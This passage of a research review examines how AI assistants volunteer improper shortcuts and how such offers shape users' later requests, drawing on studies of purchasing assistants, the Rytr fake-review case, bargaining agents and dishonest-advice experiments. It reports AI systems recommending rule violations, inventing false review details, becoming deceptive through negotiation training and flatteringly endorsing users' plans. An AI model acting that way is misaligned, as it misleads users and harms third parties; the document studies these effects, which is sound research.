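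The assistants mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 recommendations that went against it. Sometimes they explained why they were overriding it, and sometimes they only named it. This openness helps a supervisor who reviews the chats, but its effect on the employee is less clear. An employee who reads that certified vendors cost almost twice as much and that audits are rare learns that there is a rule and can choose to follow it, but also gets an argument for breaking it that works just as well for the next purchase. The researchers wrote the employee's messages, so the experiment can't show which effect is stronger in real people.

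In a follow-up, the employee only asked the assistant to double-check. Assistants that had recommended an uncertified vendor often switched to a certified one, while those that had complied with the certification requirement mostly kept their original answer. An assistant may therefore withdraw a shortcut when questioned, but users who like the shortcut have no reason to question it.

How often agents take improper shortcuts may be a poor guide to how often they propose them, and the evidence is mixed on which is more common. Proposals may be rarer because an agent has to put a shortcut like the beach lie into words to propose it, and the investment cap example suggests that models are reluctant to commit some violations once someone has spelled them out. However, the purchasing assistants named the rule and recommended breaking it anyway. An agent might also propose something it would not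 do by itself, since the decision would then be the user's.

### When the rule is unclear

Some shortcuts are hard to classify as proper or improper. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes one from a simulated airline help desk. The airline's policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets passengers upgrade to a better cabin, where changes are allowed. The policy does not cover whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this two-step route for the customer, and others refused. Cao considers both responses defensible.

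When the test's maintainers later revised it, they treated the workaround as right in one task and wrong in another, though both tasks depend on this same gap. A score for improper behaviour would therefore depend partly on which answer the scorer agreed with. The Denver trip has the same difficulty, so anyone measuring the rate of "improper" proposals should report doubtful ideas separately from false ones.

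### Advice on tax, prices and negotiation

Nobody appears to have tested how often 2026 models volunteer improper shortcuts to people who want help with tax, pricing or negotiation.

The nearest general test is *HALO*, in which twenty experts judged 8,000 responses from ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in everyday situations where nobody had asked for anything. Even the best model's responses were acceptable only 72.9% of the time. Of the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too far, for example by exceeding the user's authority and making a purchase when the evidence supported only a reminder. The experts judged timing, scope and evidence, but not whether a suggestion was lawful or fair to other people, so a well-timed and well-documented suggestion to cheat could in principle be judged acceptable.

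*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models could analyse, complete and invent strategies for minimising US tax. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. Because the researchers asked for strategies, this shows that a model can devise one when asked, but not whether it would volunteer one.

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants played online sellers who set up automatic pricing rules. Depending on the group, the software warned them about price wars, let them consult a chatbot, or offered ready-made strategies. Most of these features raised market prices. Prices were highest when the software supplied a strategy that responds to a rival's moves in kind, and access to the chatbot did not raise them further. This suggests that offering sellers a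 strategy can lead them to charge customers more. However, the researchers chose the warnings and strategies, and sellers had to seek out the chatbot's advice.

In the negotiation studies, too, the agents do the bargaining themselves instead of advising a user. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training bargaining agents to maximise their own gain made them more deceptive, even though the training did not reward deception itself. In *PieArena* (2026), agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share of the deal. An agent that learned from such results might well advise its user to bluff, but these studies don't test that.

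A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give an agent the freelancer's receipts and calendar, ask it only to sort them, and have tax experts grade every unrequested idea as lawful, doubtful or false. They should also record whether the agent recommended each idea or raised it with a warning. Users' exposure also depends on how many suggestions the agent makes. If 2% of its suggestions are improper, and the suggestions are independent, a session with ten of them has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one improper suggestion. With one suggestion per session, the chance would be 2%, even though the suggestions are no better.

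### Rytr's invented details

A real product has come close to volunteering falsehoods. Rytr, an AI writing service, offered a template for testimonials and reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, gave examples of its output in a 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr wrote a review by a happy dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. When another user entered "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", the review praised the contractor for handling the insurance paperwork.

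The tool is partly obeying the user, since someone who types a few vague words into a review template may well want a fake review. But the tool supplied the specific claims, and users saw them before deciding whether to publish, so the draft works much like a proposal. In web design, *Deception at Scale* (2025) similarly found at least one deceptive design in more than half of the online-shop components that language models produced. Those models are now old, and a developer may not notice a deceptive design as easily as a shampoo user would notice an invented dog in a review.

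Rytr settled the case by agreeing to stop offering the review service, and the FTC made the order final in December 2024. The FTC withdrew the entire order on 22 December 2025. *Rytr*, a timeline kept by the advertising watchdog TINA.org, lists no later step. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners explained that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the false reviews, and that the tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft to edit. They also found that the order burdened AI innovation. They did not dispute that Rytr had produced the quoted reviews.

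According to the complaint, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. These totals don't include the order of each person's requests, so they can't show whether anyone started with an honest review, saw what the tool would invent, and then asked for more.

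## How an offered option becomes the next request

When an agent mentions Denver flights to a freelancer, the freelancer may ignore the idea, turn it down, accept it, or come back a month later with a request that builds on it. "Yes, add the Denver flights" only accepts what the agent proposed, while "find everything we can class as business" asks for more. Researchers have often counted how many offers people accept but have rarely checked how people's own requests change afterwards, so most of the evidence is about acceptance.

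### Accepting and composing

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any of them. An agent's suggestions can nudge users through defaults, ordering and ease of selection, even if nobody planned it.

A default is whatever happens if the person does nothing. The agent could write "I've classed Denver as business, tell me if you'd rather I didn't" or "shall I class Denver as business?" The freelancer is equally free to choose in both cases, but one who never replies gets the deduction with the opt-out wording and goes without it when the agent asks. Defaults also make uptake harder to measure, because silence after an opt-out message looks like acceptance in a log even if the freelancer never read it.

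People favour whichever option comes first, a habit that ByteDance's engineers had to correct for in their click data. More users would probably choose Denver if an agent listed it above the mileage than below it.

Ease is the difference between accepting a request and composing one. Suppose the freelancer asks for something whenever

v − m − c > 0

Here v is the expected gain, m is the freelancer's discomfort about bending a rule, and c is the effort of making the request, all in dollars. Say the Denver deduction is worth $48 on average and the discomfort is $30. Thinking of it takes $15 of effort, and putting it into words another $10. The total is 48 − 30 − 25 = −$7, so the freelancer never asks. Once the agent has proposed the deduction, typing "yes" takes perhaps $1 of effort, so the total becomes $17 and the freelancer accepts.

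On the next trip, if the agent says nothing about the option, the freelancer still has to find the words but already has the idea. The total is now 48 − 30 − 10 = $8, so they ask unprompted. Their request is bolder than before, although their discomfort about the rule is still $30. A rise in aggressive requests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people's scruples have weakened, because some people may already have been willing and lacked only the idea or the energy.

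Some evidence suggests that effort matters this much. *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of online shopping in which "one-click" buttons led to more impulsive buying. The content-feed experiment in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* more directly compares accepting an offered option with composing a request. For half of its 28 participants, the AI opened with a remark about what they had been viewing and offered clickable options. For the other half, it displayed "How can I help you?" and waited.

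People who were offered options typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 73 in the other group, and browsed an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1. When the AI waited, only 7 of the 14 participants used the chat in the first five minutes. Of the other seven, four said they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon.

In the first round, 13 of the 14 people with options only clicked. Nine people came back for a third round, and four of them switched to typing their own requests. An option may give people a starting point that they then develop, but four people are only weak evidence for this. The people with options reported feeling about as much in control as those who had to speak first, so users may not experience this kind of help as steering.

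The experiment is limited as evidence about shortcuts. The AI that spoke first also described people's browsing habits, which may have helped them as much as the options did. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu, which runs feeds of this kind. Also, asking for more travel posts breaks no rule, so the discomfort m was zero throughout.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz that tested whether dark patterns, interface designs that mislead or pressure users, could move people towards things they would otherwise avoid. Subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a suspicious service, compared with a control group. Aggressive ones provoked a backlash, but people often didn't notice the subtle ones. An honest suggestion about Denver is not a dark pattern, so the doubling is a poor guide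 to its effect. But because people often miss subtle steering, their complaints may not reveal all the steering that works.

### An unrequested remark about dinner

Dubiel and colleagues tested unrequested advice. Thirty people ordered three-course meals from a voice assistant called Food Genie, choosing between two dishes for each course. A member of the research team secretly selected the assistant's replies.

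Each person ordered three meals. During the first, the assistant gave no feedback. During another, it told the person, without first asking permission, that a dish they had chosen was high in cholesterol, and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. During the remaining meal, it offered feedback once the person had finished choosing, and warned them about salt only if they accepted.

People rated the assistant 0.93 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it commented unasked than when it gave no feedback, but one point less appropriate on an eleven-point scale. When it commented, they also listened to the menu again more often and took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer its question about changing their choice.

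It is less clear whether people changed their orders. Dubiel and colleagues report more reconsiderations with either kind of feedback than with none, but conclude that the unrequested remark did not lead people to change their selections. The test for that conclusion appears to compare the two kinds of feedback with each other, so it can't rule out a difference between the remark and no feedback. The meal without feedback also always came first, so people may have listened again more often later simply because they had got used to the assistant.

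Ratings of persuasiveness are no substitute for measuring whether people follow a recommendation. In an earlier experiment that Dubiel and colleagues describe, people found a debating-style synthetic voice more persuasive than an audiobook-style one, but they followed both voices' recommendations equally often.

In interviews afterwards, eleven people preferred the assistant to ask first, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred the unrequested version. Eleven found the feedback patronising and unwelcome, although most participants considered it relevant. One felt guilty about ignoring the advice because the voice sounded like a real person.

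This remark pushed people towards restraint. An agent could do the same for the freelancer by pointing out that the IRS would probably reject the Denver flights. People may well resent an offer to save them money less than criticism of their dinner, so a tempting shortcut could irritate them less than the remark did in this experiment.

### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

The most direct evidence from ordinary use comes from ChatGPT histories that 300 users obtained under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and donated to Karnam and colleagues. The histories contained 825,000 turns, each a user's message and the reply. The researchers analysed about 756,000 of them, from January 2023 to October 2025. Using old conversations largely avoids the problem that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

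The researchers looked for steering, which they defined as a follow-up question or a request for more information at the end of a reply. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each reply together with the user's next message and judged whether the user had gone along with it. Users followed the model's direction in 18.3% of turns and did not follow it in 24.6%. In the other 57.1%, the model made no attempt. The success rate of the attempts was therefore

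18.3 / (18.3 + 24.6) ≈ 43%

The share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Longer conversations could explain some of that rise, because they contain more chances to follow a suggestion. If users followed one after a constant 4% of replies, the chance that a conversation included a followed suggestion would be 12% with 3 replies (1 − 0.96³) and 50% with 17. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the conversations averaged only six turns and turns without any attempt at steering became less common after the release.

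Whether users followed ChatGPT's suggestions also depended on how they were using it. GPT-4o labelled ChatGPT an assistant when it carried out tasks, an advisor when it gave expertise, and a companion when it chatted as an equal. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of advisor conversations. In another 55.6% of advisor conversations, ChatGPT made suggestions but the user followed none of them.

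Sorting receipts is assistant work, but a question about deductions is closer to advice, and finance was the second most common topic when people used ChatGPT as an advisor. If tax conversations follow the advisor pattern, users will not follow up on many of an agent's offers. The high follow-up rate for companions may partly reflect the kind of questions they ask. Anyone who wants to keep talking about their day will answer "how did that make you feel?", and that answer counts as following up.

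The broad definition of steering affects the main result in the same way. If ChatGPT asks "which tax year are these from?" and the user types "2025", that counts as a success. Accepting an offer to look for more deductions also counts, but only that is uptake of a suggestion. Karnam and colleagues do not separate the two, so answers to clarifying questions could make up much of the 43%.

They also found that people disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations in which they followed a suggestion, and in about 40% of those in which they rejected every suggestion. Some of that gap comes from the definition, because a user who answers "what is your income?" counts as following the model's direction and also discloses personal data.

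The researchers checked a sample of 262 turns by hand and found that GPT-4o's steering labels were 75% accurate. These errors could make the true success rate higher or lower than the measured 43%. It would be 32% if a quarter of the turns labelled as followed were really rejections, and 57% if a quarter of the turns labelled as rejections were really followed.

Like other chat records, the histories have no control group. Every donor had at least 100 conversations, and people who find the suggestions useful may be more likely to become such habitual users.

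Nobody coded whether requests became more aggressive, which is the largest gap for this report. The 18.3% would include both a user who accepted a packing list and one who accepted a plan to mislead a landlord. Researchers could reanalyse the histories by separating offers from clarifying questions and scoring the requests before and after each offer. This would show whether bold requests tend to follow bold offers, although bold users may simply receive more bold offers.

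### Offers to programmers

Experiments with programmers include the missing control group but measure a different outcome. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also volunteered suggestions. They randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the proactive assistant. The standard version offered up to three suggestions when the student paused, and waited at least 20 seconds between rounds. Another version added a button to preview each change in the student's code. The frequent version offered up to five suggestions and waited only five seconds between rounds.

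| Version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions helped students write working code, but students called the frequent one distracting and annoying, and fewer than half wanted it. Some of the benefit may come from the proactive assistant's access to the student's code, which the ordinary chat lacked. One student said the ordinary chat had no idea what they were trying to do.

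Students' click records are more relevant to later requests. Students with the frequent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the standard version (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 vs. 3.1). So a system that counts only opened suggestions would favour the version that students liked and used least.

Students could also press a button to ask for more suggestions. Those who could preview a change in their code pressed it 2.9 times per task, compared with 1.7 times for those with the standard version. This is a rare case in which researchers counted what people asked for next, and the result fits the idea that people ask for more when accepting is easy. However, Chen and colleagues treat these counts as exploratory, and the differences were not statistically significant.

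Students also accepted some kinds of suggestion far more often than others. They formally accepted a suggestion into the chat 69 times. Of these, 18 were ideas for new functions, 18 were fixes for hidden bugs, one was an explanation of existing code, and one was a pointer to documentation. People seem to prefer suggestions they can act on, and "class Denver as business" is easier to act on than an explanation of the travel rules.

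Accepting a suggestion can also help people follow the rules. The instructions for the system-building tasks included writing tests for the code, but only 13.3% of students did so with the ordinary chat, compared with 33.3% with a proactive assistant. The mileage suggestion can likewise help people follow the rules.

### When people open an offer

Two field studies recorded how people reacted to offers during their own work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* covers 229 offers to professional programmers over five days. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* covers 1,100 offers to 16 writers over a week. In both, people first saw a small notice and could open it to read the suggestion.

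| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer had just committed finished code | 155 | 52% |
| Programmer had given the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| Programmer had just declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |
| Writer had selected some text | 145 | 65% |
| Writer had finished a sentence | 295 | 44% |
| Writer had paused | 660 | 36% |

People were most receptive when they had just finished a task or selected some text. An agent that suggests a deduction right after sorting the receipts is therefore likely to find the user receptive, whether or not the deduction is proper. Programmers were least receptive just after declining an edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed, and one compared them to advertising. A freelancer who has just rejected the Denver idea may be similarly impatient with another suggestion, though a programmer who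 declines an edit usually objects to its quality, not its ethics.

Users also open many suggestions that they don't accept. Only 27% of the programmers rated the AI's suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The writers asked the AI to insert a suggestion into their text 244 times and kept the result 206 times, or 19% of all offers.

Both studies probably overstate how welcome such offers would be in general. In the programming study, active use fell from 18 computers on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the later figures come mostly from people who chose to keep using the tool. In the writing study, the writers had set up their AI partners themselves and decided what each one should comment on, so they had invited the suggestions in advance even though they didn't prompt each one.

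Three of the writers worried that a button offering to write the text for every suggestion could encourage over-reliance and narrow the directions they explored too early. One of them thought people were "prone to just maybe always click it" and avoided the button when he wanted to develop an idea further.

Narrowing is different from escalation, in which successive requests become more aggressive. If people increasingly choose from what the agent offers, their requests will come to resemble its offers. This could make a bold freelancer more cautious if the agent proposes only lawful deductions, or a cautious one bolder if it proposes doubtful ones. The writers' worry is plausible but unconfirmed, because the study had no comparison group and did not measure how varied their ideas were.

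### Whose idea it was

*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-to-use suggestions in story writing with ones that leave the user to work out the details. Fifteen people each wrote two story outlines while a second participant, hidden from them, played the AI with help from a language model. In one session the "AI" offered complete next sentences that the writer could insert with a click. In the other it offered questions and possible plot directions that the writer had to develop.

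Writers reported more autonomy and ownership when they got the open-ended ideas. They also rated the AI's contribution lower and found the work more mentally demanding. With only 15 writers, the size of these differences is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a sentence feels more like your own when you write it in response to a question than when you click to insert the AI's.

Writers typed at about 1.2 times the session average just after a suggestion. The researchers take this as evidence that suggestions help people who are stuck. But the hidden helpers chose when to speak, and they tended to speak when a writer had stalled. Someone who has stalled usually speeds up again anyway. At least one writer went from receiving suggestions to asking aloud for them when stuck.

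This makes uptake harder to measure. If the agent writes "class Denver as business" and the freelancer replies "yes", the log shows where the idea came from. If the agent asks "have you thought about how to treat the Denver trip?", the freelancer may write the bold request in their own words and later remember it as their own idea. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a software engineer recalled that one suggestion "became like a kind of my idea". Researchers who count only literal acceptance would miss such requests, and asking users whether the agent influenced them might miss them too.

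### Steering that people notice

The coding assistant's frequent suggestions and the remark about cholesterol annoyed people because they could tell they were being interrupted or judged. That irritation offers some protection, since people who resent an offer are less likely to accept it, but it doesn't protect them from steering they don't notice.

Shi and colleagues studied what users notice in conversation. They define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive ways of steering users, intentionally or not, towards beliefs, decisions or actions they might not otherwise adopt. Their eleven types include undisclosed promotion of brands, false authority (such as a model speaking as if it were a lawyer) and "interaction padding" (long-winded replies and excessive follow-up questions). In interviews, 34 people compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one for each type.

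Participants readily spotted false authority, commercial motives, intrusive questions and overconfidence. They often missed politeness, flattery and wordiness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted the manipulation once they recognised it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

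People in real conversations probably notice less than these participants did. The participants saw the two replies side by side, and the interviewers asked them about manipulation. All were between 18 and 29, and many studied computing or design. A freelancer sorting receipts the night before a tax deadline has no neutral reply to compare with and is concentrating on a task they may not feel qualified to judge.

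The side-by-side method also meant that participants judged replies to other people's questions, so the study shows which kinds of steering people can recognise, but not how often they would have followed it in their own chats.

Commercial pressure could make such steering harder to spot. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service was testing "sponsored follow-up questions" as advertisements. Someone who clicks one sends the advertiser's question as their own next request. A label may help users recognise it as an advertisement, but a tax agent's proposal to class Denver as business would carry no label.

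## What unasked advice to cut corners does to people

Opening a suggested travel post or accepting a code fix breaks no rules, so studies of uptake reveal little about whether people would follow a suggestion to cheat. Researchers on dishonesty have tested this directly by giving people unsolicited advice to lie, then letting them lie for money. These experiments measure what people do right after the advice, not what they later ask an AI to do, but they are the best evidence on whether such advice makes people more willing to break rules.

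### The die-roll task

In a die-roll task, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but in a large group, honest reports should average 3.5, and one in six (16.67%) should be a six. If a group's reports are well above those figures, some of its members are lying.

The share of sixes also gives a rough estimate of how many people told the most profitable lie. Suppose that everyone who rolls a six reports it, and that a share L of the others falsely report one. Then

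share of sixes = 1/6 + (5/6) × L

If 30% of a group reports a six, L is 16%.

Earlier studies cited in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) linked lying about dice to dodging fares on public transport and missing work without a reason, so the task has some relevance to everyday dishonesty even though it looks artificial. However, it covers only one kind of dishonesty. Reporting a false six is plainly a lie, like claiming the beach holiday on the freelancer's tax return, and the task has no equivalent of the arguable Denver trip. People also tell the lie themselves in this task, whereas in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's experiments they had a machine report for them.

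### Advice from people and from GPT-J

Leib and colleagues recruited 367 people to write advice for future players. Some writers stood to earn £3 if a reader reported truthfully, and others if a reader reported a six. The texts had to be at least 50 words long and could not mention numbers or the writer's bonus. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to write similar advice. Two coders checked that the texts were coherent and clear, and GPT-J's passed more often than the human ones. From those that passed, the researchers drew 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts each from the human writers and GPT-J.

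Another 1,817 people then did the die-roll task. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and reporting a six was worth £3, though the researchers paid only a random tenth of the players. One group received no advice. Players in the other eight groups each read one piece of advice before reporting and were told it was meant to help them decide. The eight groups covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and disclosed or undisclosed source.

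Players without advice reported an average of 3.98, so some people lied without any encouragement. The table gives the averages for everyone else.

| Advice | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from GPT-J | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Dishonest, from GPT-J | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 4.59 |

When players didn't know the source, GPT-J's dishonest advice raised the share of reported sixes from 20.65% to 32.44%. By the formula above, L rose from about 5% to about 19%, so nearly one in five players who had not rolled a six claimed one. With dishonest advice from a person, the share of reported sixes was 38.91%, but the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant.

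The average report rose by 0.61 points, about three times the gap between men and women in the same experiment. At 50p a point and a one-in-ten chance of payment, the increase was worth about 3p to the average player. People had little reason to lie, but also little reason to feel that a lie hurt anyone, so it is hard to guess how the same advice would affect people with a $5,000 tax bill at stake.

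Writers of dishonest advice earned their bonus only for sixes, which may have made their texts unusually pushy. The researchers therefore recruited 207 more writers who would earn whatever their reader earned, and retrained GPT-J on their texts. In four further groups, this advice also raised reports, although the evidence was weaker for one of the AI groups (p = 0.066). Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, later reran the analysis on the original data, with no new participants, and confirmed the main results, which makes a calculation error unlikely.

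The experiment comes close to the comparison that a study of agents would need, because it randomly assigned players to receive the suggestion or nothing. It also rules out some explanations for how the advice affected them. Players already knew that a six paid most, the advice didn't make a six easier to report, and nobody had an earlier shortcut to build on, which leaves something like permission as the explanation.

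Obedience to the researchers can't fully explain the effect of the dishonest advice. Players may have thought the researchers wanted them to lie, since the researchers had supplied the text, but the honest advice came from the same researchers in the same way and had no detectable effect.

Leib and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to discount advice, especially unasked advice. The dishonest advice evidently overcame that reluctance. But the advice was a whole paragraph about a single decision, a much stronger push than one line about Denver under a list of receipts. Each player also read only one text and rolled once, so the experiment can't show what repeated advice does.

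### Why honest advice had no effect

After honest advice from GPT-J, players reported 4.00 on average, practically the same as with no advice. Leib and colleagues suggest that people use advice as a justification. Someone tempted to lie already knows that honesty is right, so a reminder adds nothing, but they might welcome an excuse to lie.

The difference may also arise partly because reports had more room to rise than to fall. Without advice, the average report was 2.02 points below the maximum of six, but only 0.48 above the honest average of 3.5. Dishonest advice covered about 30% of the distance to six. Honest advice of equal strength would have covered 30% of the distance to 3.5, a drop of only 0.15 points. The experiment could easily have missed a drop that small, since its 95% confidence interval for the effect of honest AI advice runs from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31.

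An earlier experiment by the same team makes the arithmetic explanation less convincing. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) used a paired version of the task, with 1,572 participants and an older model, GPT-2. Two people each rolled a die, and both earned money only if they reported the same number. The first to report could receive advice. The average first report was 4.22 with no advice, 4.99 after dishonest AI advice and 4.22 after honest AI advice. Honest advice of equal strength should have lowered the average by about 0.3 points, but it didn't change.

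So the asymmetry is probably real for plain lies, though both experiments come from one team. Neither experiment tests whether an agent's designers could offset a tempting shortcut with a reminder to follow the rules, because no player read both kinds of advice.

### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

Policymakers often recommend disclosure as a protection against AI influence, and the EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves. Here, disclosure had no measurable effect. Players who knew that GPT-J had written their dishonest advice reported 4.61, compared with 4.59 for those who did not know. The second group could not tell from the text who had written it. When the researchers offered money for a correct guess, 401 of 803 players guessed right, no better than chance.

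The researchers told players in the undisclosed groups that there was a 50% chance an AI had written the text, so the study only tested the difference between even odds and certainty. Disclosure might matter more to someone who had assumed the adviser was human. The freelancer is unlikely to assume that, since people who use an agent know what it is. Knowing that an AI had written the text didn't make the 2023 players any more resistant to bad advice.

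### What the players thought afterwards

After the task, players rated over-reporting on scales from 0 to 100. These are the averages for players who knew the source of their advice.

| Over-reporting is... | After honest advice | After dishonest advice |
|---|---|---|
| common | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| justifiable | 28.5 | 41.0 |
| appropriate | 26.0 | 33.9 |

Players who considered over-reporting more common or more justifiable reported higher numbers, even among people who had read the same kind of advice. Ratings of how appropriate over-reporting was did not predict reports once the analysis included the other ratings. This fits the permission route and suggests that the message "everyone does it" may matter more than "this is right".

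Players also rated who was responsible for their report, from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average was 27.6, with no significant difference between AI and human advisers, and the ratings did not predict what players reported. The researchers had suggested in their 2021 paper that AI advisers could serve as scapegoats. These later ratings give that idea little support, at least when people tell the lie themselves.

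The ratings cannot prove that changed beliefs caused the lying, because players gave them after reporting. Someone who has just claimed a false six has a motive to call it common and excusable. Suppose that honest players rate the justifiability of over-reporting at 30, and that players who lie rate it at 60 afterward. If advice raises the share of liars from 20% to 40%, the average rating rises from 36 to 42 and the ratings predict the reports, even if the advice changed nobody's opinion before the roll.

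People who have always believed that everyone cheats may both lie more and give higher ratings. The table also compares dishonest advice with honest advice, so some of the gap could come from honest advice lowering the ratings. Even if the beliefs did come first, they leave most of the effect unexplained, since adding all four ratings to the analysis reduced the estimated difference between dishonest and honest advice only from 0.59 to 0.40 points.

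Researchers could test this better by collecting the ratings from some people after they read the advice but before they roll. An even better test would be to tell randomly chosen players how often others over-report and see whether their own reports change.

### Current models and live conversation

GPT-J is far weaker than any agent in use in 2026, and players could not talk to it. It is unclear whether repeating the study with a current assistant would strengthen or weaken the result. Companies now train suggestions on users' reactions, which might make bad advice more persuasive, but a current assistant might also decline to write a paragraph in favour of lying.

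No published experiment seems to have repeated the die-roll test with a current model in a live conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest. About 420 people entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it.

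People gave an average of £30.40 without advice, £28.30 after talking to a person and £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect. The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly a £10 drop to a £1 rise for ChatGPT compared with no advice.

People found ChatGPT much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with their 65. It also gave people little reason to change their minds, endorsing their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenging one. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier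 and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective.

This does not contradict the die-roll results, because nobody had instructed ChatGPT to favour selfishness, keeping a prize is not cheating, and the participants knew they were there to discuss their decision. It shows that people can rate a chatbot as highly convincing and still behave much as they would have without it, as the diners with the voice assistant may have done.

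The finding that human and AI advice work equally well may not extend to other decisions. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice. They also cite work on whether advice softens the punishment of selfish choices, in which the source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed, but not how much others would pay to punish them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes such a design, in which people read advice from GPT-4 or a human before choosing between a selfish and a prosocial option.

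### Accountants and unclear rules

Human advisers volunteered shortcuts long before AI agents did, and tax preparation is the best-studied case. *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991) describes tax preparers as enforcing clear rules and exploiting ambiguous ones. Such a preparer would stop a freelancer from deducting a beach holiday but might suggest deducting flights to Denver if the rules on them were ambiguous.

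The model behind this idea assumes that a tax preparer can reduce a client's penalty if the tax agency rejects an ambiguous item. Professional help therefore makes an ambiguous claim safer, but not an obviously false one.

If AI agents behaved similarly, an average score could hide their effect. On the 0-to-3 scale used before, 100 freelancers working without suggestions might make 80 requests that score 0, ten that score 2 and ten that score 3. With suggestions, they might make 76 that score 0, 22 that score 2 and two that score 3. The average is 0.5 in both cases, even though doubtful requests (score 2) have more than doubled and most of the false ones (score 3) have disappeared. A study of agents should therefore report how many requests receive each score.

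### Whether clients want aggressive advice

In tax research, an aggressive position is one that lowers the client's tax where the law is unclear. Researchers have long debated whether clients demand such positions or advisers supply them. The answer could help show whether an agent's suggestions mostly serve wishes that people already have or create requests they would not otherwise make.

Hite and McGill (1992), in *An Examination of Taxpayer Preference for Aggressive Tax Advice*, gave a national sample of US taxpayers ambiguous situations and a preparer's recommendation. They varied the recommendation, the chance of an audit and whether a severe penalty was possible. On average, taxpayers did not prefer aggressive advice. Similarly, Frecknall-Hughes, Gangl and colleagues (2023) surveyed 500 self-employed people in Austria and found that they hired tax advisers more to avoid trouble with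 the authorities than for financial gain.

These averages support the supply account, but they don't show a minority with different tastes. Sakurai and Braithwaite surveyed 2,040 randomly selected Australians for *Taxpayers' perceptions of the ideal tax adviser*. The most popular ideal was an honest, risk-averse adviser who causes no fuss. Others wanted someone who would minimise tax cautiously. By far the least popular was the "creative accountant", who plans aggressively and knows what the tax office is checking.

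Taxpayers also tended to have an adviser with the qualities they valued most, so the few who wanted a creative accountant had probably found one. But when the published version, *Taxpayers' Perceptions of Practitioners* (2003), combined people's ideals with their views of their actual advisers, it could no longer separate cautious tax minimisation from the aggressive kind. A client who wants only careful savings may therefore get riskier advice without recognising the difference.

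Advisers also respond to their clients. *Determinants of Tax Professionals' Advice Aggressiveness and Fees*, which draws on questionnaires about real tax-planning work, found that more aggressive clients received more aggressive advice. What clients want and what advisers suggest probably both contribute, and the balance may differ between clients.

### Why clients' choices distort the comparison

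Suppose tax records show one accountant's clients deducting far more doubtful trips than another's. As with chat records, the gap may overstate the effect of the advice, because clients who already wanted to deduct such trips may have chosen an accountant known for allowing them.

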